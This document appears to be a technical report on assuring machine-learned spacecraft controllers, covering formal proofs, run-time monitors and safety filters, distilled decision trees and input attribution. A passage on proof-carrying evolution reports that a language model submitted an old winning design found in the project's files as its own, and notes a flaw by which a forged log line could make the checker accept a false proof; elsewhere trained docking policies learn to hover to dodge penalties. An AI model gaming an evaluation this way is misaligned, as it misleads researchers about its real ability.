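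For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the property to be proved. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement that is precise enough to check an "actionable specification". He considers the lack of such specifications a bigger obstacle than the size of networks. Engineers could write one for ACAS Xu because they already knew how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means. They can't write one for a network that recognizes birds, since no formula defines a hummingbird. A lander that has to recognize safe ground in a photograph poses the same problem. Engineers could still prove that the lander's controller responds correctly once another system has marked the hazards.

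The model of the machine may be wrong as well. A proof for a 12-kilogram spacecraft doesn't cover the same spacecraft after it has burned two kilograms of fuel, unless the proof allowed for a range of masses. A proof that assumed InnoCube's wheels respond instantly would not have covered their delays of up to 20 seconds. Engineers can include such variations, but each makes the proof harder, and some make it impossible. For example, no certificate can guarantee that every step brings an underwater vehicle closer to its dock if the current may be as fast as the vehicle.

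Even the treatment of time can change the result. The simplest method, an Euler step, assumes that velocity stays constant until the next command. With one newton of thrust for one second, the docking spacecraft would move about four centimetres further than that method calculates. A more accurate method, zero-order hold, keeps the command constant between updates and calculates the resulting motion. When Jain and colleagues switched from the first method to the second, the ranking of their best controllers for pursuing a moving target changed. One of the four tools in the control-loop competition assumes that the network updates its command continuously, although the problems specify fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system.

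Sensor error creates another gap, because the certificate describes the true state and the network receives only an estimate. Jain and colleagues proved that some of their controllers still work if measurement errors stay within a stated limit. That helps with ordinary noise, but it wouldn't have prevented DART's collision with a satellite, which happened while the spacecraft's software estimated that the two were 130 metres apart. A proof that allowed for errors that large would have to treat almost any command near the satellite as dangerous.

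Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, whereas flight computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number just above 1 can change only in steps of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is larger than the smallest drop that Mandal and colleagues' certificate allows. In the worst case, rounding could therefore cancel the progress the proof guarantees. Requiring a larger drop would solve this but make the certificate harder to find. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, account for rounding.

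Rounding has also caused trouble in the competitions. Organizers used to accept counterexamples that broke a requirement only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a borderline counterexample no longer overturns a proof. The organizers also specified which version of the software checks the answers, because another version might round differently. For a spacecraft, engineers should rerun any counterexample, and any case that narrowly passes, on the flight processor.

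Finally, verification software has bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Another tool gave 955, the most of any, which its developer blamed on a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. A false proof is more serious than a false counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, because it could put a dangerous controller into orbit. The organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, engineers can run two unrelated tools on the same property and investigate whenever the results differ.

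## How can simpler software contain a learned controller's mistakes?

Run-time assurance checks each command as the controller issues it, which is much easier than proving that a neural network will never issue a bad one. The checking software needs to consider only the machine's present state and the latest command, whereas a proof has to cover every state the machine might reach.

One of its successes came in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software only had to predict that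 the aircraft would hit the ground, not detect that the pilot was unconscious.

The same arrangement works with a neural network in the pilot's place. At each step, the network proposes a command. A monitor predicts how the machine would respond and checks whether trusted software could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the trusted software alters or replaces it.

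Because the check doesn't depend on how the network works, engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. This is useful because retraining can invalidate the network's own test results. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not substitute for that confidence.

### The last safe moment to brake

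Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a target 50 metres away, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v with braking a takes a distance of v² ÷ 2a, so the fastest safe speed at distance d is:

v = √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1.0 metre per second

If braking starts five seconds late, the spacecraft first travels 5v metres at full speed. The distances then have to satisfy:

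5v + v² ÷ 0.02 = 50

v ≈ 0.95 metres per second

Allowing for a five-second braking delay lowers the speed limit by only 5%. Without that allowance, a spacecraft that approaches at 1.0 metre per second and brakes that late hits the target at about 0.32 metres per second. Delays can be longer. InnoCube's reaction wheels sometimes took 20 seconds to respond after they were switched on, and thrusters that slow would reduce the limit to 0.82 metres per second.

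A monitor has to check speed and distance together, and act while recovery is still possible. At 1.0 metre per second, the spacecraft needs 50 metres to stop, so if it is moving that fast ten metres from the target, a collision is already inevitable. The maximum safe speed at that distance is 0.45 metres per second. A monitor that watched only for contact with the target would react too late to prevent the collision.

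For many machines, no simple formula separates the states that allow a recovery from those that don't, so the monitor can run a quick simulation. It predicts the effect of the network's command followed by a backup manoeuvre, and checks that the machine breaks no limits and ends up somewhere it can safely stay. For a car, that could be a standstill. For a spacecraft near another, it could be an orbit that carries it around its target without using fuel. Simulation copes well with changing surroundings because engineers only have to update its inputs, but sensor noise makes the prediction less accurate the further ahead it extends.

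### Switching and filtering

A switching system leaves the network in full control until the last safe moment, then hands over to a backup controller. In the example, the backup would brake at full thrust. The designers also have to decide when to return control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the spacecraft is safe, it may immediately accelerate again and trigger another switch. This rapid switching, called chattering, can waste fuel and wear out thruster valves. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until the spacecraft meets a stricter condition, such as slowing to half the speed limit.

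A filter makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the machine safe. The usual kind uses barrier functions, which also appear in proofs completed before launch, but here the software evaluates them during operation. Let x be the machine's state, u_des the command the network wants and u the command that the filter sends. The machine's state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how it would move by itself and g describes the effect of the command. Each limit i has a function hᵢ that is positive when the machine is inside the limit and zero at its edge. At every step the filter solves this problem, choosing only among commands that the actuators can carry out:

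minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every limit i

The first term of the condition is the rate at which hᵢ changes. The function α is zero when hᵢ is zero and increases as hᵢ does, so the machine can approach a distant limit quickly but has to slow its approach as it gets closer. At the limit, hᵢ must not decrease.

In the braking example, h = 0.02d − v² is positive whenever the spacecraft can still stop. Let u be its acceleration towards the target, and choose α(h) = 0.02h. The distance shrinks at a rate v and the speed grows at a rate u, so the condition becomes:

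−0.02v − 2vu + 0.02h ≥ 0

u ≤ −0.01 + 0.01h ÷ v

Suppose the network asks for full forward thrust, 0.01 metres per second squared, when the target is 50 metres away. The filter's response depends on the speed:

| Speed (m/s) | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Effect on the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.020 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.005 | Half the forward thrust |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.0055 | Moderate braking |
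| 1.0 | 0 | −0.01 | Full braking |

α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 0.1h, the filter would let the spacecraft accelerate at full thrust even at 0.8 metres per second, and would have to brake harder later.

A filter can enforce several limits at once. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, designed one with nine limits for a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that inspects another by flying around it. The limits cover position, speed, orientation, temperature and power. Temperature is hard to limit because a command affects it only indirectly. A torque changes the spacecraft's rotation, which changes its orientation, which changes how much sunlight heats each side. To limit such a quantity, the filter has to trace this chain mathematically back to something the command changes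 directly.

Monitors also differ in how much computing they need during operation. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) defines four designs for the same docking problem, partly to compare their computing needs. Each design uses either switching or filtering, with either a formula for the safe states or a simulated backup manoeuvre. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, a formula usually needs less on-board computing, but it may be too hard to find for a complex machine.

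If engineers train a learned controller with the filter switched on, the network may never learn to slow down, because the filter always slows it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) therefore tested learned docking policies both with and without the filter. Engineers should do the same before a flight, because if a network is safe only with the filter on, a fault in the filter leaves the spacecraft unprotected.

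Evidence from orbit is still missing. The run-time assurance on AFRL's CubeSat operated only in shadow mode, and Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of its performance to a later paper.

### Getting to safety or finishing the job

A recovery controller only prevents a particular kind of harm, for example by turning a satellite's panels to the Sun and contacting the ground. A replacement controller, which Hobbs and colleagues call "reversionary", takes over the network's task and tries to complete it.

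The recovery controller is usually easier to verify because it does less. InnoCube's safety cage would have switched off the network and let the satellite drift. A replacement controller has to do the network's whole job. One good reason to use the network anyway would be that it saves fuel or time in ordinary conditions, while the replacement is slower but better understood. Astrobee's ordinary controller could serve as either a recovery controller or a replacement. It held the robot still after the failed docking, but it could also have flown it to the dock.

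If a watchdog gives a warning, the spacecraft can switch to a replacement controller before it is in danger of exceeding any limit. It can then continue its mission, whereas a recovery controller would end the task.

### Checking waypoints, thrust or torque

A monitor that checked only the waypoints from AFRL's network would miss the sensor crossing the Sun between two safe waypoints. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the path the lower-level software will choose, or insert extra waypoints that lead the sensor around the Sun.

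Hobbs and colleagues find that checks at this level tend to intervene unnecessarily and can't directly enforce limits on speed or torque. A torque filter can enforce those limits because it acts on the motion itself. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes one that keeps a spacecraft's line of sight within a limit despite outside disturbances. Such filters are often difficult to use for commercial reasons. Different suppliers may provide the network and the attitude-control unit, and the team that writes the monitor may have no access to the torque commands.

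A monitor near the motors may also need to run more often than the network, which Dunlap and colleagues explored in training. In the braking example, checking once a second delays braking by at most a second, which lowers the speed limit by only 1%. A machine moving quickly near an obstacle would need more frequent checks.

### A docking policy with no monitor

The alternative is to teach the network the limits and leave out the monitor. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network of 75,273 parameters to dock a refuelling satellite with its client. They imposed 17 limits, including an approach corridor and a closing speed that depended on distance. Whenever the simulated satellite broke a limit, the simulator could end the run, and larger breaches made this more likely,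 so a policy that breaks limits tends to lose its future rewards. If each step in breach carries a 10% chance of ending the run, the policy has a 35% chance of lasting ten such steps.

The trained policy docked in 78.7% of simulated episodes, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. A classical controller docked in every episode but broke limits on 33.1% of steps. The trained policy's aggregate violation rate was about a third of the classical controller's.

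This doesn't settle which controller is better. The classical controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, and it violated limits that this sum can't express. An operator might get better results by adding a filter to the same controller. Training made the network's violations rarer but didn't eliminate them, and there was no monitor to catch the rest.

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCoCaT* that a small satellite lacks the computing power to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is why some engineers leave the monitor out. That may be true of a filter with many limits, but the braking filter needs only one line of arithmetic. A team could therefore put a simple filter on the most dangerous limit and rely on training for the others.

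*SCoCaT* also describes how training on limits can go wrong. Within half a metre of the port, the satellite had to stay below 0.05 metres per second or risk a penalty. Just outside that distance, it could collect almost the same reward without the risk. In simulations of a 6U CubeSat, policies trained with an existing method learned to hover there. They passed 97.1% of the limit checks but never completed a docking. The researchers then added a separate learning signal for being in the docking position, which the penalties couldn't reduce. The success rate rose to 61.3%, and compliance fell to 94.5%. A policy trained without limits docked in 93.1% of episodes, with 83.9% compliance.

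*SCoCaT* then tested the improved method on a laboratory platform that floats on air. It reached and held the docking position in three of four runs. In simulation its compliance was about 99%, but on the platform it broke the limit on turning speed during 68% of steps. *SCoCaT* attributes this mainly to the platform's thrusters, which can only switch fully on or off, five times a second. A filter might not have prevented the breaches with such coarse thrusters, but a monitor would have detected them. Training also left out variations in sensor noise, so the tests provide little evidence of how the policy would cope with poor position estimates.

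*Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) treats formal safety guarantees at run time, commonly from barrier functions, as a requirement for using learned policies on real spacecraft. In its review of earlier work, *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes run-time safety filters for single inspection spacecraft and for groups of them. The reliability of such a guarantee depends on how accurate the underlying information and model are.

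### Wrong positions and weak thrusters

A barrier filter that relied on DART's false position would not have prevented its collision. DART's software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away. At that distance, with the braking power in the example, the filter would allow speeds up to 1.6 metres per second. DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, so the filter would have let it continue into the satellite even if it had the correct speed.

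That is why DART's investigators wanted an independent sensor for collision avoidance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for a British defence laboratory. They divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the machine's health and its behaviour, and ask engineers to look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim in the argument. A position estimate that several guards share is an obvious defeater, because a single error could disable them all.

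A monitor with accurate measurements can still have the wrong model of the machine. If the thrusters deliver 20% less braking than expected, a spacecraft that starts braking from 1.0 metre per second at 50 metres hits its target at about 0.45 metres per second. Designing for the weaker thrust would lower the speed limit at 50 metres to 0.89 metres per second.

Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, build this caution into the filter by assuming the worst disturbance within a stated range. They prove that the spacecraft stays safe and docks in a finite time, and they test the controller in simulations of docking and of landing on an asteroid. Since a disturbance can always push the spacecraft slightly off, they define docking as reaching a small region rather than an exact point. Because the filter assumes the worst disturbance,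 the spacecraft has to avoid some safe paths even when nothing disturbs it. The proof doesn't cover disturbances outside the stated range, such as a thruster that sticks open.

### When no command satisfies every limit

Limits that are reasonable separately can conflict. A spacecraft with a nearly empty battery may need to turn its panels to the Sun, while an overheating component on the same side needs shade. The filter then can't find an action that satisfies both limits, and the software may stop with an error while both the battery and the component are at risk.

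Dunlap and colleagues deal with this by giving each limit a slack variable δᵢ, which lets the filter relax the limit at a cost set by a weight wᵢ:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + Σ wᵢδᵢ²

subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ δᵢ for every limit i

A negative δᵢ lets the spacecraft breach a limit, and a large weight keeps the breach small. The paper recommends a weight of zero for limits that the spacecraft must never break. But in the formula as printed, a zero weight would remove the penalty for breaking them. Engineers should instead fix δᵢ at zero for those limits, which removes the slack.

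Two unbreakable limits can still conflict. Engineers can rank the limits before launch so that the filter relaxes the less important one first, but the ranking may need to change during the mission. For example, saving fuel matters more than keeping to a corridor when the target is far away, but a spacecraft about to hit something should use as much fuel as it needs to avoid the collision.

### Stepping in too often

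A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly intervenes in one check out of 10,000 would interrupt the network more than eight times a day. Each interruption might spoil an observation or use fuel. Operators who see many false alarms may also be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Caution can make a task impossible as well as slow. Suppose engineers allow for a five-second delay, thrusters 20% too weak and a position error of five metres. At 50 metres, the speed limit only falls from 1.0 to 0.81 metres per second. But when the measured distance is five metres, the spacecraft might already be touching the target, so the monitor can't permit any approach. Unless its position measurements improve as it gets closer, the spacecraft will wait outside the port forever, like the *SCoCaT* policies that learned to hover.

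Filters help because they correct a command without ending the task. Hobbs and colleagues note that this also saves scarce test time in orbit, since a test can continue near a limit where a switching system would have stopped it. Engineers should count needless interventions in simulation as carefully as missed dangers, and record every intervention in flight and the command that caused it.

### Nowhere safe to go

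In the braking example, a spacecraft that stops short of its target can try again, but a vehicle beneath an ice shelf can't simply stop and wait. Reaching a safe state might mean returning to open water, so the monitor would have to intervene while the battery still holds enough energy for the trip.

A lander has even fewer options. One that is descending at 20 metres per second, with an engine that can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, needs 100 metres to stop. If a replacement controller takes one second to get ready, during which the speed stays constant, the handover has to begin at least 120 metres up. If the monitor switched at 110 metres, the lander would hit the ground at about 6 metres per second, even if the network had been about to brake correctly.

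The monitor therefore needs a deadline for switching as well as criteria for when to switch. Before the deadline, it can switch to the replacement controller as soon as it detects a problem, provided the replacement can complete the landing from the lander's current speed and tilt. After the deadline, a filter may still correct individual commands, but stopping the network would destroy the lander.

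## Can the controller be built so that engineers can read it?

A monitor can contain a network's mistakes, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. Engineers could instead choose a controller they can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where a wrong decision does serious harm.

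Rudin objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler one to explain it. The explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases it gets wrong. It may also reproduce the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. When something goes wrong, engineers have two models to troubleshoot.

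She also disputes that readable models perform worse. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In her own work on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions far more. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions may never need an opaque model.

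Neither work is about controllers. A satellite's inputs fit Rudin's condition, since most of InnoCube's 39 inputs are physical quantities such as angles and wheel speeds. But a controller's errors affect its next inputs. A readable copy that matched the network on 99% of commands would still differ from it 864 times a day at one command a second.

### Trees, formulas and short programs

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a command.

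A formula can be shorter still. Jain and colleagues use this one to turn a spacecraft:

u = ω × Jω − e − Kω

Here u is the torque, ω the rate of rotation, J the spacecraft's resistance to turning, e the pointing error multiplied by a set of gains, and K a set of positive gains. The first term cancels a gyroscopic effect, and the other two form a proportional-derivative controller like InnoCube's ordinary one.

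A short program can combine questions and formulas. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program calculates three scores from the car's position and speed, then picks the action with the highest score. Trying a few values near the valley floor shows that the car pushes left if it is already moving left and otherwise pushes right, except near top speed, where it coasts.

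Engineers can also keep a classical control law and use learning only to find its gains. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for High-Precision Spacecraft Formation* (Pirayeshshirazinezhad, 2025) does this for two spacecraft that fly a kilometre apart to form an X-ray telescope. A neural network chooses the gains and predicts the resulting energy use and error, while explicit rules decide when the mission moves from one phase to the next. Engineers can read the whole flight controller if the network sets the gains before launch. If the network keeps changing them in flight, engineers can still read the control law but can't easily predict how the controller will behave.

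### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an early method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record each state together with the network's command.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and find out what the network would have done in each.
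4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies and found, on two groups of control tasks, that including such states works better than copying only the network's own runs.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of state s is:

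w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward expected if the network controls the machine from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the machine first carries out command a in state s and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by giving the worst possible command in that state. On the CubeSat it would be small when the Sun is far from the sensor's view and large near the 45-degree limit, so more of the tree's questions would deal with states near that limit.

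For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree (counting both questions and leaves) that played perfectly. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For simplified Pong, a 31-node tree won every test game, but verification software then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it.

The original network didn't have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one question at the top to handle it, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. They then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

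Later work has improved on VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train the whole tree directly, without first training a network, and get results competitive with imitation.

### A tree for the CubeSat

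Suppose engineers distil the CubeSat's network and get this invented tree, in which θ is the angle between the Sun and the target:

1. Is the current from the solar panels below 0.1 amperes? If so, point at the target.
2. If not, is θ at least 45 degrees? If so, point at the target.
3. If not, is θ at least 12 degrees? If so, point 30 degrees beyond the target, on the side away from the Sun.
4. Otherwise, point directly away from the Sun.

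A reviewer can find the first fault with simple arithmetic. When θ is 12 degrees, the third rule points the sensor 42 degrees from the Sun, 3 degrees too close. The threshold should be 15 degrees. Only about one random target in 160 lies between 12 and 15 degrees from the Sun, so a hundred random tests would miss this fault more often than not.

The first rule is more dangerous. In training, a low current always meant that the satellite was in Earth's shadow, where the Sun can't damage the sensor. If a panel's cable breaks in sunlight, the current also drops, and the satellite will point at its target even if the Sun is directly behind the target. The tree would still pass verification if the engineers had excluded low current in sunlight as impossible.

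The third rule also makes the satellite's aim jump. At 45 degrees it points at the target, and at 44.9 degrees it points 30 degrees away, so slight measurement noise could swing it back and forth. Pointing 45 − θ degrees beyond the target would remove the jump. The tree also leaves no margin for error. If the satellite can miss its waypoint by 5 degrees, the two thresholds should be 50 and 25 degrees, and it should never aim more than 25 degrees beyond the target.

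The tree doesn't check where the sensor currently points, so it can't prevent the sensor from sweeping across the Sun as the satellite turns to a safe waypoint. A reviewer could notice the missing check before any test or proof covered the movement between waypoints.

### How much performance is lost?

The CubeSat's tree is easy to read because it has only four leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distilled networks for ten simulated control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Each task has its own scoring scale, on which higher is better.

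| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Moon lander, on-off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Moon lander, adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simple tasks but earned about half as much reward on the running and walking tasks. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves caused the loss. VIPER came within about 4% of a weaker network on the running task, but its tree had 9,757 nodes.

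They then removed leaves to make the trees easier to read. For the lander with adjustable engines, the average score fell from about 236 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. A score of 200 counts as solving the task, but individual landing scores had a standard deviation of 91, so many must have fallen well short. For a spacecraft that lands only once, a low chance of a bad landing matters more than a good average score.

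Decision trees are used because people can read them, but a large tree is hard to review in full. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches a command after ten questions, so an investigator could easily trace one bad decision after a failure. But a reviewer who spent a minute on each leaf before launch would need about 17 hours, and might still miss how the rules interact over time. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls deep VIPER trees explainable but not interpretable, because people can't work through the calculations themselves. Kohler and colleagues find that a small network can be shorter to write out in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

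Trees are also poorly suited to smooth commands. A proportional-derivative controller is a one-line formula, but a tree with a fixed command in each leaf can only approximate it in steps. If the pointing error and the rate of rotation are each divided into ten ranges, the tree needs up to 100 leaves. A satellite whose three axes affect one another has six inputs, so its tree needs up to a million.

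The losses on running and walking are therefore evidence against trees more than against readable controllers in general. Kohler and colleagues found that no form of policy was best on every task. The best compromise was a small network for a lander and a tree for Pong, while none of their simpler policies solved a game with 180 inputs. For turning a satellite with good sensors, engineers already have readable formulas that work, so anyone proposing a network should have to show that it does better. Neither InnoCube's network nor Astrobee's has clearly done better.

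### Searching for a law and its proof together

In October 2026, Jain and colleagues published proof-carrying evolution, a way to improve such formulas. Engineers fix the form of the control law, and the computer searches for its gains. Each candidate also includes the numbers for the certificate that would prove it works.

A language model receives the best candidates so far, with their scores, and proposes eight new ones every third round. The rest come from random changes to earlier candidates. A checker tests every certificate, and the best candidates go on to the next round. The search can return only a design whose certificate passes. The language model is not used in flight, because the spacecraft carries only the formula.

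One task was to dock from just over a metre away without breaking a speed limit, and designs were ranked by how few one-second steps their certificates guaranteed it would take. Over 20 runs each, the median guarantee was 38 steps with GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.5 with GPT-6 Astra, 68.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 95 with gpt-oss-120b. The best standard classical method guaranteed 52. The researchers then added a classical method that also tuned the certificate for speed. It reached 40, and they detected no difference between it and the two leading models. Choosing a good certificate seems to matter more than using a language model to choose it.

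An experiment without a language model tested whether engineers could leave the proof until the end. A random search chose docking controllers by simulated performance alone and produced 10,120 new designs, none with a valid certificate. Of these, 9,399 passed a quick check for stability. The researchers tried to find new certificates for all of them and succeeded for two. They then repeated the search with the same measure of performance but reserved half the places in each round for certified designs. This time, 515 of 10,120 new designs had valid certificates.

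The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe, since a different kind of certificate might exist for some of them. But an operator who needs a proof can't use them as they are. Engineers should therefore decide what they want to prove before they start the search, and during the search reject designs that can't meet it.

Attitude control was harder. The score was the largest pointing error from which the certificate guaranteed that a spacecraft starting at rest would recover. The researchers' own hand-tuned law reached 126.9 degrees, and every search method had a lower median:

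| Method | Median guarantee (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned law | 126.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing every proposal | 115.7 |
| Best classical search | 105.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 105.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing every proposal | 93.7 |

One Opus run reached 128.2 degrees, though its guaranteed recovery was slower than the hand-tuned law's. Each search started from a deliberately weak design and had only 120 proposals, so the results show how well the searches improved on weak starting designs, not the best they could find. Still, an engineer with a good hand-tuned law would have gained little from most of these runs.

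The checker also had to withstand cheating and mistakes. In an early trial, a language model found an old winning design in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The certificate was still valid, but the result didn't measure the model's ability, so the researchers discarded it and hid the files. A review of their software found that a forged line in a log could make it accept a proof of a false statement, and they fixed the flaw.

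### A clear formula for the wrong machine

Another task was to chase a target that tries to escape. One of the leading laws is easy to read. Leaving out small corrections for the orbit, it gives the acceleration u for a position error x and a relative speed v:

u = −0.75x − 1.75v

The search used Euler steps, in which thrust affects the position only at the next step. In that model, this law cuts the error by at least three quarters every second after the first. Under the more accurate zero-order hold, it overshoots, and in the slowest case the error shrinks by only about a third each second.

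Jain and colleagues rechecked 12 pursuit designs with the more accurate model. The six that had looked best could now guarantee only to get within a distance 2.9 to 4.7 times as large as before. For the other six, that distance grew by 4% to 55%. Engineers can't see this problem by reading the formula, although it is simple enough to recalculate by hand. Even when a controller is readable, they have to compare the model with the real machine.

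A readable law would probably not have saved DART or Schiaparelli either, because both acted on wrong estimates.

The inputs to a readable policy may also come from an opaque network. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils video-game policies into trees, but a neural network first reduces each image to 16 numbers. An engineer can easily follow a rule such as "if feature 7 is above 0.3, move left", but learns little from it without knowing what feature 7 measures. VIPER's Pong tree instead used named quantities, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which people can check against the screen.

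If a lander uses a readable rule to choose its landing site but a neural network produces the hazard map, it would be misleading to call the whole system readable. The readable rule is still worth having, because engineers can review it separately and test the map against known terrain.

### Do people find faults more easily?

There is little evidence that people understand readable controllers better. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. Those studies concerned models that sort data into categories, such as protein functions, but a controller's behaviour also depends on how one command leads to the next.

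Kohler and colleagues measure how long a computer takes to compute one command and the size of the written-out policy. Ringer and Tokic count the leaves of a decision tree and call for user studies to test whether such measures reflect human understanding. A tree with more leaves may be easier to read than a smaller one if its questions concern familiar quantities.

Qian and colleagues showed participants scenes from video games together with the readable policy, and asked them to work out the agent's next action. Participants also watched clips of the original and readable policies and rated how much they trusted each one's decisions. The first task tests whether people can follow the rules, which they would need to do before correcting them. The trust ratings are less useful for safety, because people may trust a faulty controller that looks sensible.

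For a spacecraft, readability matters mainly if it helps reviewers find more faults. An experiment could test this by planting errors like those in the CubeSat's tree, giving some engineers the tree and others the network with its test results, and comparing the errors each group finds and how well it fixes them. The repair of the Pong tree suggests that experts can correct a readable policy, but verification software had already given them an example of the failure, which showed them where to look.

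## What can engineers learn from inside an opaque network?

When no readable controller does a task well enough, engineers can still look inside the opaque network that does it. They know the strength of every connection, and in a simulator they can record every activation (the number a unit outputs) for any observation they choose. But they don't know what those numbers mean.

Knowing what a network's internals mean could help a mission in three ways, and each needs its own kind of proof before it counts as evidence in an assurance case.

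| Use | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Finding faults before launch | The explanation points to a fault, and a test then reproduces it |
| Warning during operation | Known rates of false and missed alarms on new runs, and enough notice for a fallback to take over |
| Diagnosing an anomaly | Correct causes for faults planted on purpose, using only data that would reach the ground |

Pirayeshshirazinezhad uses "explainable" in another sense, to describe the forecasts of energy use and error that accompany a network's chosen gains. The forecasts help an operator judge the gains but don't show how the network arrived at them.

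### Which input caused the command?

Input attribution divides a network's output among its inputs. Suppose a tiny invented network tells the CubeSat how many degrees, y, to turn away from its target. Its input s is 1 when the Sun sensor detects the Sun near the target and 0 when it doesn't. Its input p is 1 when the solar panels deliver full current and 0 when they deliver none. Training might produce either of these networks:

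Network A: y = 40 × max(0, s + p − 1)

Network B: y = 40 − 40 × max(0, 1 − s − p)

Networks A and B both turn the satellite 40 degrees when s and p are 1, and neither turns it when s and p are 0. The Shapley method, a common form of attribution, switches the inputs one at a time from 0 to 1, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes. The second switch adds all 40 degrees in network A, and the first does in network B. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each input 20 degrees in either network.

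If a panel's cable breaks while the Sun is near the target, s is 1 and p is 0. Network B still turns away by 40 degrees, but network A doesn't turn at all and points the sensor towards the Sun. The attribution was identical for the safe network and the dangerous one. It was still useful, because it credited half the turn to the panel current, which gives an engineer a reason to simulate a broken cable and so discover the difference between the networks.

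The result also depends on the starting point. If the engineers compare the dangerous moment with an ordinary sunlit one, in which p is already 1, only s changes. The method then attributes network A's whole turn to the Sun sensor, and the explanation omits the dependence on the panels.

Machines that move in cycles need a separate attribution for each part of the cycle, because an average over the whole run could hide a measurement that matters only in one part. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides the gait of a simulated running robot into phases, then identifies which measurements mainly drive the commands in each phase and what makes the policy branch.

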